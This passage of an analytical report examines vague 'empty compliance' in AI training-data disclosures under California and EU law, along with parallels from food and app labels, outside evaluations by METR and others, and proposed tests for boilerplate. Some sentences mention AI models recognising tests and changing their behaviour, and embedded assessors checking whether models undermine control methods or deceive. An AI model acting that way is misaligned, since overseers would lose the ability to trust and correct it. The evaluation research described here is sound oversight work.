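The remaining topic is how the data serve the system's purpose. OpenAI writes that they help its systems "better understand human language and the world". Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025), another summary for the same law, says that its data further the company's mission to unite emotional and raw intelligence. Neither answer connects particular data to a particular purpose.

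On several topics, the law requires companies to say whether something is true of their data, and the companies reply that it may be. Such an answer is very hard to prove false. Anthropic's reply on aggregate consumer information amounts to saying that its datasets contain such information if the sources do. Johnston points out that anyone could have written that without looking at the data.

A longer document can be less informative than a shorter one. OpenAI gives two dates that Anthropic does not. Anthropic refers readers to its system cards for the collection period, but Johnston did not find it in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI also refers readers to its system cards for more information, but the card for GPT-6 Astra contains a single sentence about the datasets.

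Johnston thinks Anthropic's summary may be the best from a leading developer but still breaks the law. Goodwin is less critical and reads both documents as attempts to satisfy the statute without giving away trade secrets. The firm expects other developers to model their summaries on these two. *AI Transparency Data Disclosures* (2025), by the law firm Weil, offered companies a questionnaire and a template for their first drafts. The third prediction, that wording will converge, depends on this kind of copying.

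Johnston also alleges that Anthropic had its own model, Claude, write the summary. Johnston cites the style, a file title that begins with "[DRAFT]", and a detection program that classed the whole text as AI-generated. Because the program's makers report one false alarm in 10,000, Johnston puts the probability at about 99.99%. That does not follow, since the probability also depends on how common AI-written documents of this kind are and how often the program detects them. In a more interesting experiment, Johnston gave Claude the text of the law and told it to be as vague as possible on behalf of an imaginary company. The resulting summaries resembled Anthropic's, with some nearly identical phrases. The test was informal, but if a program can write most of a disclosure without any information about the company, the disclosure contains very little about the company.

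### The same company under two laws

Anthropic also has to complete the EU's form, so one company's responses to two templates can be compared. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, is considerably more informative than its Californian summary.

| Subject | Anthropic's summary for California | Anthropic's form for the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | Billions of tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
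| Period of web crawling | No dates | March 2024 to July 2026 |
| Named public dataset | None | Common Crawl |
| Books | Not mentioned | "Acquired physical texts" |

The Californian document covers Claude models in general and is several months older than the EU one, but this can hardly explain the difference in the amount of training text. Johnston notes that Meta had already trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. The EU form offers three size bands, and Anthropic would have had to tick a false one to give the same impression as its Californian summary. Like the bank privacy form, the EU template gets more information from the company because it gives it less control over the wording.

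The reference to physical texts is a small disclosure against Anthropic's interest. Johnston reports that the company hired someone in 2024 to obtain books for scanning, and that it faces a $1.5 billion settlement over claims about its training data. But Anthropic gave the subject only one sentence, with no titles or numbers, and the scanning was already public.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also vague about different things. OpenAI names the models that generated synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, while Anthropic lists only kinds of model, such as "large language models". Anthropic answers "Yes" to the question about commercial licences, where OpenAI ticked "Other". Anthropic also reveals that it may train on its employees' use of unreleased models. Each company therefore shows that it is possible to give an answer the other withheld. When asked for the most relevant domain names, both give categories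 instead, though Anthropic adds that its crawl includes ".com, .org, and .net", which is true of almost any web crawl.

### How the EU summaries scored

AI Accountability Lab grades these summaries using a method described by Blankvoort and colleagues. They split the template into 242 small questions and scored each answer as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), giving more weight to the important questions. The transparency grade combines scores for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, while the usefulness grade combines scores for accessibility and comprehension.

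The large developers do badly. By early December 2026, AI Accountability Lab had graded 64 summaries, including 14 from OpenAI and Anthropic. All 14 got a D+ for usefulness. Only 11 of the 64 got a B+ or better, one from Adobe and the rest from smaller developers such as Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and Bria AI.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the large developers, because the method ignores fields that do not apply. Bria AI trained its model only on licensed data, so it had few fields to complete and little to reveal in them. The reliability of the grades is also hard to judge. One researcher scored the first summaries and then went over the scores with a second, and they recorded no disagreements. Having two people score separately, as with the FactSheets, would have better shown how much the grades depend on the grader.

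The scores for individual sections are more informative than the overall grades. Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model got an F for usefulness overall, but its usefulness scores were 100% on general information and 0% on public datasets and crawled data. Asked about its use of public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether Microsoft meant the document as its legally required summary. It still follows the same pattern as the FactSheets, with good answers where little is at stake and poor ones about the data.

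### What enforcement changed

The EU's duty applied for a year before the AI Office could enforce it. This delay allows a rough test of the first prediction, that if a law punishes blanks, developers will replace them with generic answers.

The largest developers published no summaries while nobody could enforce the duty. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found four summaries and the ambiguous Microsoft document, but none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Google and OpenAI told journalists that they were still working out what the law required. Some developers instead pointed to a passage about training data in a model card. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, which quotes Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, complained that the major developers were failing to meet even the EU's diluted standard. In March 2026, Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers are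 Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published no summaries.

The documents appeared as the deadline approached. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, is dated 2 July. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, 97 days after the model's release and four days before the AI Office gained its powers. The summary for OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was ready a day before release, so enforcement seems to have ended the delays.

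It did much less to improve the content. OpenAI's two summaries are five weeks apart and nearly identical. OpenAI changed only the model's name, the dates and the list of models that had generated synthetic data. The descriptions of text, images, audio and video are word for word the same, as is the list of website categories given in place of domain names. The AI Accountability Lab gave each summary the same two grades, a C+ and a D+.

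One of the changed dates is when web crawling began. OpenAI's form for GPT-5.5 gives about 2018, as does the company's Californian summary, but its form for GPT-6 Astra gives about March 2013. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so the new date presumably includes pages that somebody else collected, though the form does not explain this. As with company reports, a reader would have to compare the two versions to notice the change.

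This is the best support so far for the first prediction as applied to AI documents. Once large developers could be fined for not publishing a summary, they produced summaries, and graders found them vague. But the prediction is not entirely right, because the forms also contain facts that the voluntary documents lacked, such as size bands, crawl dates and the name Common Crawl. Most of these facts were answers to narrow questions on the form.

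### System cards

The long system cards that accompany leading models are the main reason to doubt that AI documentation will end up empty. They contain hundreds of test results, some unflattering. In its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI corrected a benchmark mistake that few outsiders could have discovered, and no template required it to go into such detail.

The paragraphs on training data, by contrast, repeat wording from earlier cards. Anthropic describes the data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as a "proprietary mix" of public information, public and private datasets and other sources. It used the same phrase in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI has also kept the same opening words in its sentence on datasets since GPT-5.

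Reused wording is better evidence of evasion when the facts have changed, as they have here. According to its EU form, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, none of which existed when it wrote the GPT-5 card. The stock phrase stayed the same even though the data changed, as the third prediction implies. In the same cards, the companies report new safety results for each model, so they evidently can update a document when they want to.

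Legal risk probably explains part of this difference, since a list of training data sources is more useful to a copyright holder's lawyer than a test score. Another reason may be that outside researchers can repeat many of the safety tests on a released model and publish what they find, so a vague or flattering result may soon be challenged. They have no comparable way to check a paragraph about training data.

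## Comparing what forms say with the facts

Expert graders can spot a vague answer, but they usually can't tell whether a specific one is true. The researchers who scored Google's EU form for Gemma 4 at 100% for correctness couldn't inspect Google's datasets. To check even one collection date, they would have needed server logs, a contract, an employee's account or clues in the model's behaviour.

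Researchers have checked food labels and app privacy labels against outside evidence, and have compared online platforms' reports with each other. Their results are the best available test of the fifth prediction, that accuracy will be poor where nobody checks.

### Food labels

American law requires most packaged foods to carry a panel of nutrition figures. A producer can't fill the panel with boilerplate, but the figures can be wrong. An inspector can spot a missing line by reading the label, but needs a laboratory test to check the amount of vitamin C. GAO's *Nutrition Labeling* (1994) warned that the government's visual reviews of labels would not verify the nutrient values, and that laboratories would test relatively few products.

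The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees the labels on about 80% of American food, tested 300 randomly chosen products in 1994 and another 300 in 1996. It allowed a food to contain up to 20% more calories, fat or sugar than its label stated, and required at least 80% of the stated amount of a naturally occurring vitamin or the full amount of an added one. The table combines results from GAO's *Food Labeling* (2008) with fat and calorie figures from Deseret News (1994).

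| Nutrient | Outside the allowed range, 1994 | Outside the allowed range, 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| All nutrients together | 13% | 9% |
| Fat | 6% | – |
| Calories | 7% | – |
| Iron | 32% | 31% |
| Vitamin A | 48% | 47% |
| Vitamin C | 48% | 12% |

The overall result is fairly good, since producers got most figures right even though the FDA tested very few of them. The 48% that critics of disclosure laws like to quote is the worst part of that result, and it applies to each vitamin separately.

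Producers may have taken more care over fat and calories because shoppers look for them. But vitamins are also harder to label accurately. The amount of a vitamin in a natural food depends on soil and weather, and laboratories had trouble agreeing on a standard way to measure vitamin A. Errors for vitamin C fell by three-quarters in two years, so many must have been avoidable. Nobody knows whether the first round of tests caused the improvement or producers got used to the new labels.

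The FDA then stopped taking random samples. In 2008 it told GAO that it lacked the resources and had no plans to take more. Between 2000 and 2006 it tested 1,651 other products and found violations in 401 (24%). Investigators had often picked these products because something looked wrong, such as a candy bar label that listed no fat or sugar, so the 24% doesn't measure the accuracy of labels in general. The FDA also rarely punished violations. In ten years it obtained two court injunctions over labelling, one of them against a bakery that had been breaking the agency's rules for 20 years.

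### App privacy labels

Since December 2020 Apple has required developers to show a privacy label on each app's page in its store. This is Apple's own rule, not a legal duty. The developer chooses from 32 kinds of data, such as precise location, and six purposes, such as advertising. Apple has acknowledged that it doesn't verify the answers.

In *Lalaine*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022) compared the labels with what the apps did. They installed apps on modified iPhones, where a program tapped through each one for three minutes. Other software recorded the private data each app requested from the phone and everything it sent over the internet. If an app requested the phone's advertising identifier, a long string of letters and numbers, and then sent that string over the internet, it had collected a device ID. The researchers then checked whether its label listed "Device ID".

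Of the 5,102 apps they fully tested, 3,423 (67%) had a label that did not match the app's behaviour. Most of these, 3,281, collected a type of data that the label left out. Others gave wrong or incomplete purposes for collecting data. These last errors are less certain, because the researchers used a machine-learning model to infer why an app collected the data.

The 67% doesn't apply to the whole store, because Xiao and colleagues started with 366,685 apps and concentrated on those that could request sensitive data or whose labels disagreed with their privacy policies. But three minutes of tapping will miss some of what an app does, so some of the apps that passed probably had faulty labels too.

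Many of the developers may not have known that their labels were wrong. Apps often include code from other companies, for example to count users, and the developer has to declare whatever that code collects. One such product, Flurry, collected precise location from 76 of the apps, but its instructions for filling in Apple's label did not mention location. Of 18 well-known suppliers' guides to the label, 14 were incomplete, wrong or vague. The firms that sold products based on GPT-4 to American cities had a similar problem.

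Mozilla (2023), the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, examined Google's version of these labels, which Google also relies on developers to fill in accurately. It compared the labels of 40 popular apps with the apps' privacy policies and rated 16 of the labels poor, 15 in need of improvement and only six acceptable. The developers of the other three apps had left the form blank. TikTok and Twitter stated on their labels that they did not share data with third parties, although their privacy policies said they did.

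Google objected that a privacy policy may cover all of a company's products, while a label covers one app. According to WIRED's *You Can't Trust App Developers' Privacy Claims on Google Play*, the researchers replied that they had used the policies developers linked to from the store. Google's objection still has some merit, because a company can write a broad policy to protect itself and then collect less than the policy allows. Google's form also exempts data shared with "service providers", so a developer could correctly report no sharing on the label while disclosing it in the policy. Mozilla compared two documents from the same company, which is weaker evidence than observing the data an app sends from a phone.

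### Two reports from the same platform

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to report on moderation in two ways. Each time a platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must send a "statement of reasons" to a public database, which in practice is done by software. It must also regularly publish reports with totals. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, examined all 353 million statements that eight social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days and compared them with the platforms' own reports.

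X, formerly Twitter, had the most obvious discrepancies. It reported about two million actions against accounts over 54 days, 74% of them automated. Over the 100 days, which partly overlapped with that period, it filed only 466,400 statements and marked none as automated. TikTok reported that software made 45% of its removals, excluding advertisements, but the figure in the database was 95%.

This comparison shows that a platform contradicted itself, but not which account was true. X's report was among the most detailed of the eight, so anyone judging the company by it alone would have thought well of its transparency.

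Some contradictions came from confusing definitions. Facebook said in its report that software removes posts by itself, but in the database it called every such decision partly automated, perhaps because its staff check the software's accuracy in general. Snapchat credited hundreds of reports to "trusted flaggers", an official EU title that nobody yet held, apparently because it had its own programme with the same name. The database also had no proper way to record an action against a whole account.

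The platforms left optional fields almost entirely blank. None stated the language of the posts it moderated, although most must know it. This fits the first prediction's assumption that firms leave a field empty if they legally can.

These older cases only partly support the fifth prediction. The app labels fit it well, but food producers got most of their figures right with little supervision. None of the studies compared similar firms with and without checks, so they can't show that checking would have prevented the errors. They do show that errors are common when a fact is hard to measure, it comes from another company, or the form's definitions are unclear, all of which are true of training data.

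### What AI laws ask for and what readers need

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used food labels as a warning for laws on AI training data. They identified three gaps between what such laws promise and what they deliver.

The "specification gap" is the gap between a law's purpose and the facts it requires companies to disclose. Suppose a photographer wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her pictures. California's AB 2013 requires the developer to state whether its datasets include copyrighted material, but she already assumes they do. The law does not entitle her to find out whether they include her pictures.

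The "enforcement gap" is the gap between a rule and anyone's ability to enforce it. The FDA gave up random testing even though it has scientists and laboratories, and most agencies that might check AI disclosures have few AI experts. Competitors sometimes fill this gap in the food industry. POM Wonderful, which makes pomegranate juice, sued Coca-Cola over a drink that POM said contained very little pomegranate. Regulators were investigating POM's own health claims at the time. A competitor or customer could in principle sue over AB 2013 under California's Unfair Competition Law, but would have to show a financial loss caused by the poor disclosure itself and could not collect civil penalties. A copyright holder has more to gain from an ordinary copyright suit.

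The "impact gap" remains even when the disclosed facts are true. If every good model was trained on copyrighted books, a buyer who objects has no good alternative. Firms may also find an easy way to comply. After American law required food producers to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because a producer risks less by declaring too much than too little. OpenAI did something similar when it told Californians that its data may include personal information. When every product carries the same warning, it doesn't help people with allergies or privacy concerns choose between them.

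Shen and colleagues also divided data disclosure into five levels and matched each to the questions it can answer.

| Level | What the developer provides | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | A description of the data | Does it include personal information? |
| 1b. Supply chain information | How the developer got the data, from whom and on what terms | Did the developer buy licences? |
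| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no for a particular document | Did the developer use my novel? |
| 2b. Subset access | Part of the data | Are older patients fairly represented? (This needs a large random sample.) |
| 2c. Full access | All the data | Does the summary leave anything out? |

The public summaries that California and the EU require stay at level 1. Membership access looks like the most useful next step, because it would answer the photographer's question without revealing the rest of the data. It would be expensive, though, and because a developer could answer falsely, someone would still need to see the data to verify the answers.

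### Which AI claims can outsiders check?

Shen and colleagues considered only claims about data. The table adds other claims common in model cards and system cards, whether voluntary or required.

| Claim | What an outsider can do | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored 90% on a public test | Run the test again | The exact model version and test settings |
| The training data contained none of the test questions | Look for signs that the model has memorised them | The training data |
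| The developer did not use a particular book | Try to make the model recite it | A thorough search of the training data |
| The developer licensed all its copyrighted data | Wait for an owner to complain | The data and the contracts |
| People consented to the use of their data, or data workers got fair pay | Almost nothing, unless someone complains | Company records and interviews |
| The company monitors the model when its own staff use it | Almost nothing | Internal logs and interviews |
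| The data is "diverse" | Nothing | Nothing, because the claim is too vague to be wrong |

A model's behaviour is an unreliable guide to its training data. A model can learn from a book without ever reproducing it, so failing to extract a passage is little evidence that the book was left out. Shen and colleagues also cite research in which language models completed passages word for word that were not in their training data. Reproducing a passage therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the model was trained on it, especially if the passage is short and many websites quote it.

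Researchers can also confirm a source that a developer lists much more easily than they can discover one that it leaves out. They can check a listed dataset by testing whether the model predicts its text better than similar text from elsewhere, but to find an omission they first have to guess what might be missing. Better wording can't fix this weakness in the EU form, because a developer could still describe nine of its ten main sources accurately and leave out the one that might lead to a lawsuit.

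In some ways an AI model is easier to check than a jar of food. Thousands of people can run the same test on it without a laboratory, often for a few dollars, and publish their results the same day. But an inspector can measure the vitamin C in a jar and compare it with the label, whereas nobody can recover the full training data from a finished model. Food producers have an official margin of error, while two honest laboratories can get different scores from the same AI model because they worded the questions differently or let it work for longer. Some AI models can also recognise a test and change their behaviour.

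### When outside evidence appeared

Independent testing has sometimes produced a very different number from the developer's. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. The research group Epoch AI tested the version that OpenAI released the following April and got about 10%. The released version was not the one OpenAI had announced, Epoch used a different set of problems, and OpenAI may have used more computing power, so the gap does not necessarily mean that OpenAI lied. OpenAI's figure came from an announcement, but outsiders could check a score in a model card the same way, and the developer could make the same excuses for a gap.

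Lawsuits can reveal facts about training data that no test could. In its voluntary model card for Llama 3, Meta wrote that the training data came from "publicly available sources". Court records from a lawsuit by authors later showed that Meta had used books from Library Genesis, a pirate website, to train its Llama models. Meta's phrase is arguably true, since anyone can download books from a pirate website. By using it, Meta avoided giving a specific list of sources, which would have been either damaging or false.

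American courts have also let copyright owners inspect a developer's training data. Shen and colleagues point out that an inspector might search only for exact passages, which would miss paraphrases, translations and copies with typing errors. So even with full access, whether the developer used a text can depend on what counts as use.

Outside reviewers have also corrected claims about safety. Anthropic publishes risk reports under its own safety policy, although SB 53 now requires at least a summary. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the part of the February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

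That error was small, but METR also objected that the survey had too few respondents and its questions were too crude, which made it weak evidence about the overall risk. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model. It expected Anthropic to correct the public report. A reader of the original report would have seen a specific claim backed by survey results and had little reason to doubt the count.

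According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers also drew on material from an earlier review. That material, which few outside readers could expect to get, included five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of another report, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

A claim can also be true and still mislead. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in the private version of the report the company put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Most readers would take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean something lower than 1.97, and only someone with the private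 report could have corrected them.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such access comes too late and is too narrow. A model may do harm inside the company months before its release, and many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. An evaluator can't learn about those procedures by questioning the model.

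On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six team members have company equipment, a workspace in Anthropic's offices and access to its internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that METR will publish its conclusions and that Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, and no law mandates the arrangement.

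METR's first major assessment after the announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), showed how much difference redaction can make. The evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

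Redaction mattered much less earlier in the year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The later assessment was about how fast Anthropic's research was moving, and that information is more useful to a competitor, so the difference doesn't prove that Anthropic has become more secretive.

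OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire have agreed to assess the behaviour, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models. The four organisations will publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The access is narrower than an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending six people for four months, with set limits on what they can see, to investigate whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether the company's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) points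 out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot did not keep that promise.

Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Otherwise, a company could advertise that outsiders had examined it without revealing how little they had seen.

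The assessors' independence is also in dispute. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, before Anthropic's arrangement began, that METR had too few staff and was too close to the company, and that Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time. METR also discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its criticism of the February risk report suggests that it will still find fault, but its access depends on Anthropic's goodwill. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can require developers to hand over documents.

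None of the work announced so far is an audit of a training-data summary. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as an example of material too commercially sensitive to publish. If a METR employee found a document that contradicted Anthropic's public description of its data, METR might be able to tell the public only that it had seen something important it could not describe.

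## Tests that would detect empty compliance

Empty compliance means producing documents that satisfy a duty but tell the recipient little. Most tests for it have to start with public text, because few outsiders will ever see a developer's training data or internal logs. Researchers have tried parts of two such tests on AI documents, by comparing the wording of cards and by comparing documents over time. Nobody appears to have run three other proposed tests on AI cards: matching anonymous cards to models, measuring how much readers learn, and auditing a random sample of claims.

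### Comparing the wording

The easiest test uses measures of boilerplate and specificity from research on company reports. A researcher collects the cards of similar models released in the same year, deletes the template's headings and instructions, and scores each section separately. A section on training data is probably boilerplate if it shares many phrases with other developers' cards and has few names, dates or figures. The test needs only the text, so it works for both voluntary and required documents.

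Related models will probably cause many of the false alarms. Laufer and colleagues compared pairs of models on Hugging Face, where cards are mostly voluntary, and found that models descended from the same original resembled each other much more than random pairs did. The labels attached to two adaptations of one model were even more similar to each other than to the parent's labels. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants. If they all use the same sentence to describe its training data, that sentence can still be informative, because it is true of one family and false of the rest. The researcher should therefore compare each card only with cards from other families.

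Software can also disguise boilerplate by rewording it. A language model could turn "a diverse collection of data from public and licensed sources" into "a varied corpus drawn from open and commercially obtained material". A program that looks for shared runs of words would miss the match, but neither phrase has a name or a date, so both would still score zero for specificity.

A developer can raise that score too, by adding harmless details. Wu and colleagues looked at 18 popular voluntary cards and found that 17 had sample code, 16 linked to the software site GitHub and 16 linked to a research paper. Those details are useful, but they would raise the score of a card that had nothing specific on data or limitations. Scoring each section separately prevents most of this inflation.

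### Screening 1,000 cards

The wording test makes too many mistakes to justify a fine, but it can pick out cards for a person to read. As an invented example, suppose a regulator has 1,000 cards, of which 30% are empty, and a program that catches 80% of the empty cards and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| | Empty | Informative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 70 | 310 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 630 | 690 |
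| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Of the 310 cards the program flags, 240 (77%) are empty. If an expert needs half an hour per card, reading the flagged ones takes 155 hours instead of the 500 needed for all 1,000. The expert should also read a random sample of the other 690, because otherwise nobody would know about the 60 empty cards the program missed.

The same program's flags would be much less reliable where empty cards are rare. If only 5% of the 1,000 cards were empty, it would flag 40 of them and 95 informative ones, so just 30% of its flags would be right. The program would also do worse once developers learned to rephrase. If it caught only 40% of the empty cards in the original example, 63% of its flags would still be right, but it would miss 180 empty cards instead of 60.

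### Matching cards to models

Boilerplate is equally true of other models, so readers should be unable to tell which model it describes. To test a card for boilerplate, a researcher could delete the names and links from its training-data section and give the section to a reader along with fact sheets on four similar models. The fact sheets would have to come from sources other than the cards, such as research papers, court records and independent tests. The reader would then pick the model that the section describes.

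Readers who guessed would be right 25% of the time, or about 10 times in 40 separate trials. They would get 16 or more right less than 3% of the time, so a score of 16 would be good evidence that the sections contain information about particular models.

The four models should come from the same developer, because companies have recognisable habits of wording. A reader who knows that Anthropic writes "proprietary mix" and OpenAI writes "diverse datasets" could match cards to companies without learning anything about the data, but could not tell OpenAI's sentence about GPT-5 from its sentence about GPT-6 Astra.

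Readers might also fail because the models are almost identical, or because the fact sheets contain too little information. The researcher can check for this by mixing in some sections that are clearly specific, such as Nvidia's warning that PeopleNet may miss objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels. If readers can't match those either, the test is flawed. A developer could pass the test by including one distinctive but trivial fact in each section, so the researcher should repeat it with those facts removed.

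### Measuring what readers learn

A card can be unmistakably about one model and still repeat what anyone could have found in the model's files. An information-gain test would measure what the developer's card adds:

1. Before reading the card, a researcher writes 20 factual questions, such as which languages the developer tested, and finds the answers in other sources.
2. A card generator writes a control card from the model's public files, without seeing the developer's card.
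3. Some readers, chosen at random, answer the questions with the developer's card and the rest answer them with the control card.
4. The gain is the difference between the two groups' average scores.

Lacko and Pappalardo compared two mortgage forms in a similar way. The hardest part of testing AI model cards like this would be finding the correct answers. Outsiders can find them if the developer publishes its training data, but for a closed model they would need the developer's confidential records.

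The control card needs checking as well. When Toma and colleagues had a program only rearrange 48 existing cards, it added or misinterpreted information about the model's developer in eight cards, its date in five and its licence in four. Such mistakes would mislead readers of the control card and make the developer's card look better than it is. Readers should also be able to answer "the card does not state this", so the researcher can tell missing information from misleading information.

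A small gain can have an innocent explanation. If readers get 18 questions right with the control card and 19 with the developer's, the developer has probably published so much elsewhere that its card has little to add. If the scores are 3 and 4, the developer has disclosed almost nothing anywhere. The gain is one question in both cases, so the researcher should publish both scores.

That would also expose the most obvious trick, removing facts from the public files to make the card look more valuable. A developer that knew the questions could answer only those, so the questions should change each round.

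### Auditing a sample of claims

None of the tests so far would reliably catch a specific lie. For that, an auditor could list every checkable claim in a card, choose some at random, and compare them with contracts, logs or the auditor's own tests. If a share *p* of the claims is false and the auditor checks *n* of them, then:

> chance of finding at least one false claim = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5% of claims are false, each claim checked has a 95% chance of being true, and the chance that all 45 are true is about 10%. The auditor therefore has about a 90% chance of finding at least one false claim.

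| Share of claims that are false | Chance that 45 checks find one | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36% | 230 |
| 5% | 90% | 45 |
| 10% | 99% | 22 |

Auditors already use such numbers in other fields. The US housing department's audit guide (HUD 2011) recommends 48 checks for the 5% case and 23 for the 10% case, slightly more than the formula gives. A US rule on fuels, reproduced by the compliance firm J. J. Keller, sets a sample of 29 for 95% confidence that no more than 10% of items are wrong.

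The formula assumes a very long list of claims. RDocumentation, an online manual for the statistical language R, describes a second calculation that accounts for the list's length. If a card has 60 checkable claims and three are false, an auditor needs only 32 checks for a 90% chance of finding one.

An auditor who wrongly rejects 2% of true claims has a 60% chance of making at least one false accusation when checking 45 claims on an accurate card. The developer should therefore be able to respond to each apparent error before the auditor publishes it.

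A developer could defeat a simple audit by padding the model card. Suppose five of a card's 100 claims are false. An auditor who checks 45 claims at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim. If the developer adds 400 true but trivial claims about file formats and office addresses, that chance drops to 38%. Auditors can prevent this by drawing a separate sample from each important section.

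Vague claims are harder to catch than false ones, because an auditor can't check a phrase like "diverse datasets". A card written entirely in boilerplate would pass an audit that counted only false claims. Auditors should also publish the number of checkable claims in each section.

The main obstacle is access. The outside assessors now working with Anthropic and OpenAI could do some of this checking, but only if their agreements covered it. METR found a miscounted survey answer in Anthropic's risk report while reviewing the company's argument, but one error found that way can't show how common errors are.

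### Comparing documents before and after a duty begins

The forecast of empty compliance is about what a legal duty does, so the most direct test is to watch a duty take effect. Researchers would score the same fields before and after the starting date, for developers that the law covers and for similar developers that it doesn't. The change among the uncovered developers shows roughly what would have happened anyway. These figures are invented:

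| Kind of answer | Covered, before → after | Uncovered, before → after | Difference in the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 40% → 10% | 42% → 37% | −25 points |
| Generic | 35% → 60% | 34% → 36% | +23 points |
| Specific | 25% → 30% | 24% → 27% | +2 points |

Here the duty led developers to fill in many blanks, but nearly all with generic answers. A researcher who looked only at the covered developers would have attributed a five-point rise in specific answers to the duty, instead of a two-point rise.

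No study appears to have made this full comparison for AI documents. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, come closest to its "after" half. They searched for mentions of the AI Act in more than 4.2 million Hugging Face cards describing models, datasets and demonstration apps. They collected the cards within two months of the EU gaining the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Only 1,394 cards (0.033%) had a relevant mention. Of the 1,012 model cards among them, 955 had a statement about compliance or responsibility, typically a sentence or a paragraph long. One told users in the EU that their use was "subject to applicable EU regulations, including the AI Act". They concluded that such statements focus on who is responsible and give little information about how anyone complies.

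This looks like boilerplate, but it is weak evidence about the effect of the law. Most models on the site are probably not general-purpose models, and a developer can comply without mentioning the Act. The study also collected the cards only once. Hugging Face keeps a history of changes to each card, so someone could use the earlier versions to run the other half of the test.

Any comparison of documents from two periods has to use the same scoring rules for both. The yearly averages of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades voluntary disclosure, are hard to compare because its methods changed. In 2024, for example, the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and the companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, according to Wan and colleagues. Rescoring the old documents under the new rules would solve part of this problem.

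Finding a fair comparison group is harder. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than those that hadn't, mainly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. But companies chose whether to sign, and the more open ones may have been more willing to. Legal cut-offs give a better comparison because companies have less control over which side they fall on. For example, California's SB 53 requires risk summaries only from developers with revenue above $500 million, although very few companies are close to that cut-off.

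A duty could also look weaker than it is if covered developers improve their documents before it starts, or if developers without a duty copy the documents of those that have one. Researchers can check for early improvement by scoring documents from several earlier years. They should also repeat the calculation as if the duty had begun a year or two earlier. If an "effect" still appears, the method is unsound. Ho and colleagues used this test to undermine the finding that restaurant grades had reduced illness in Los Angeles.

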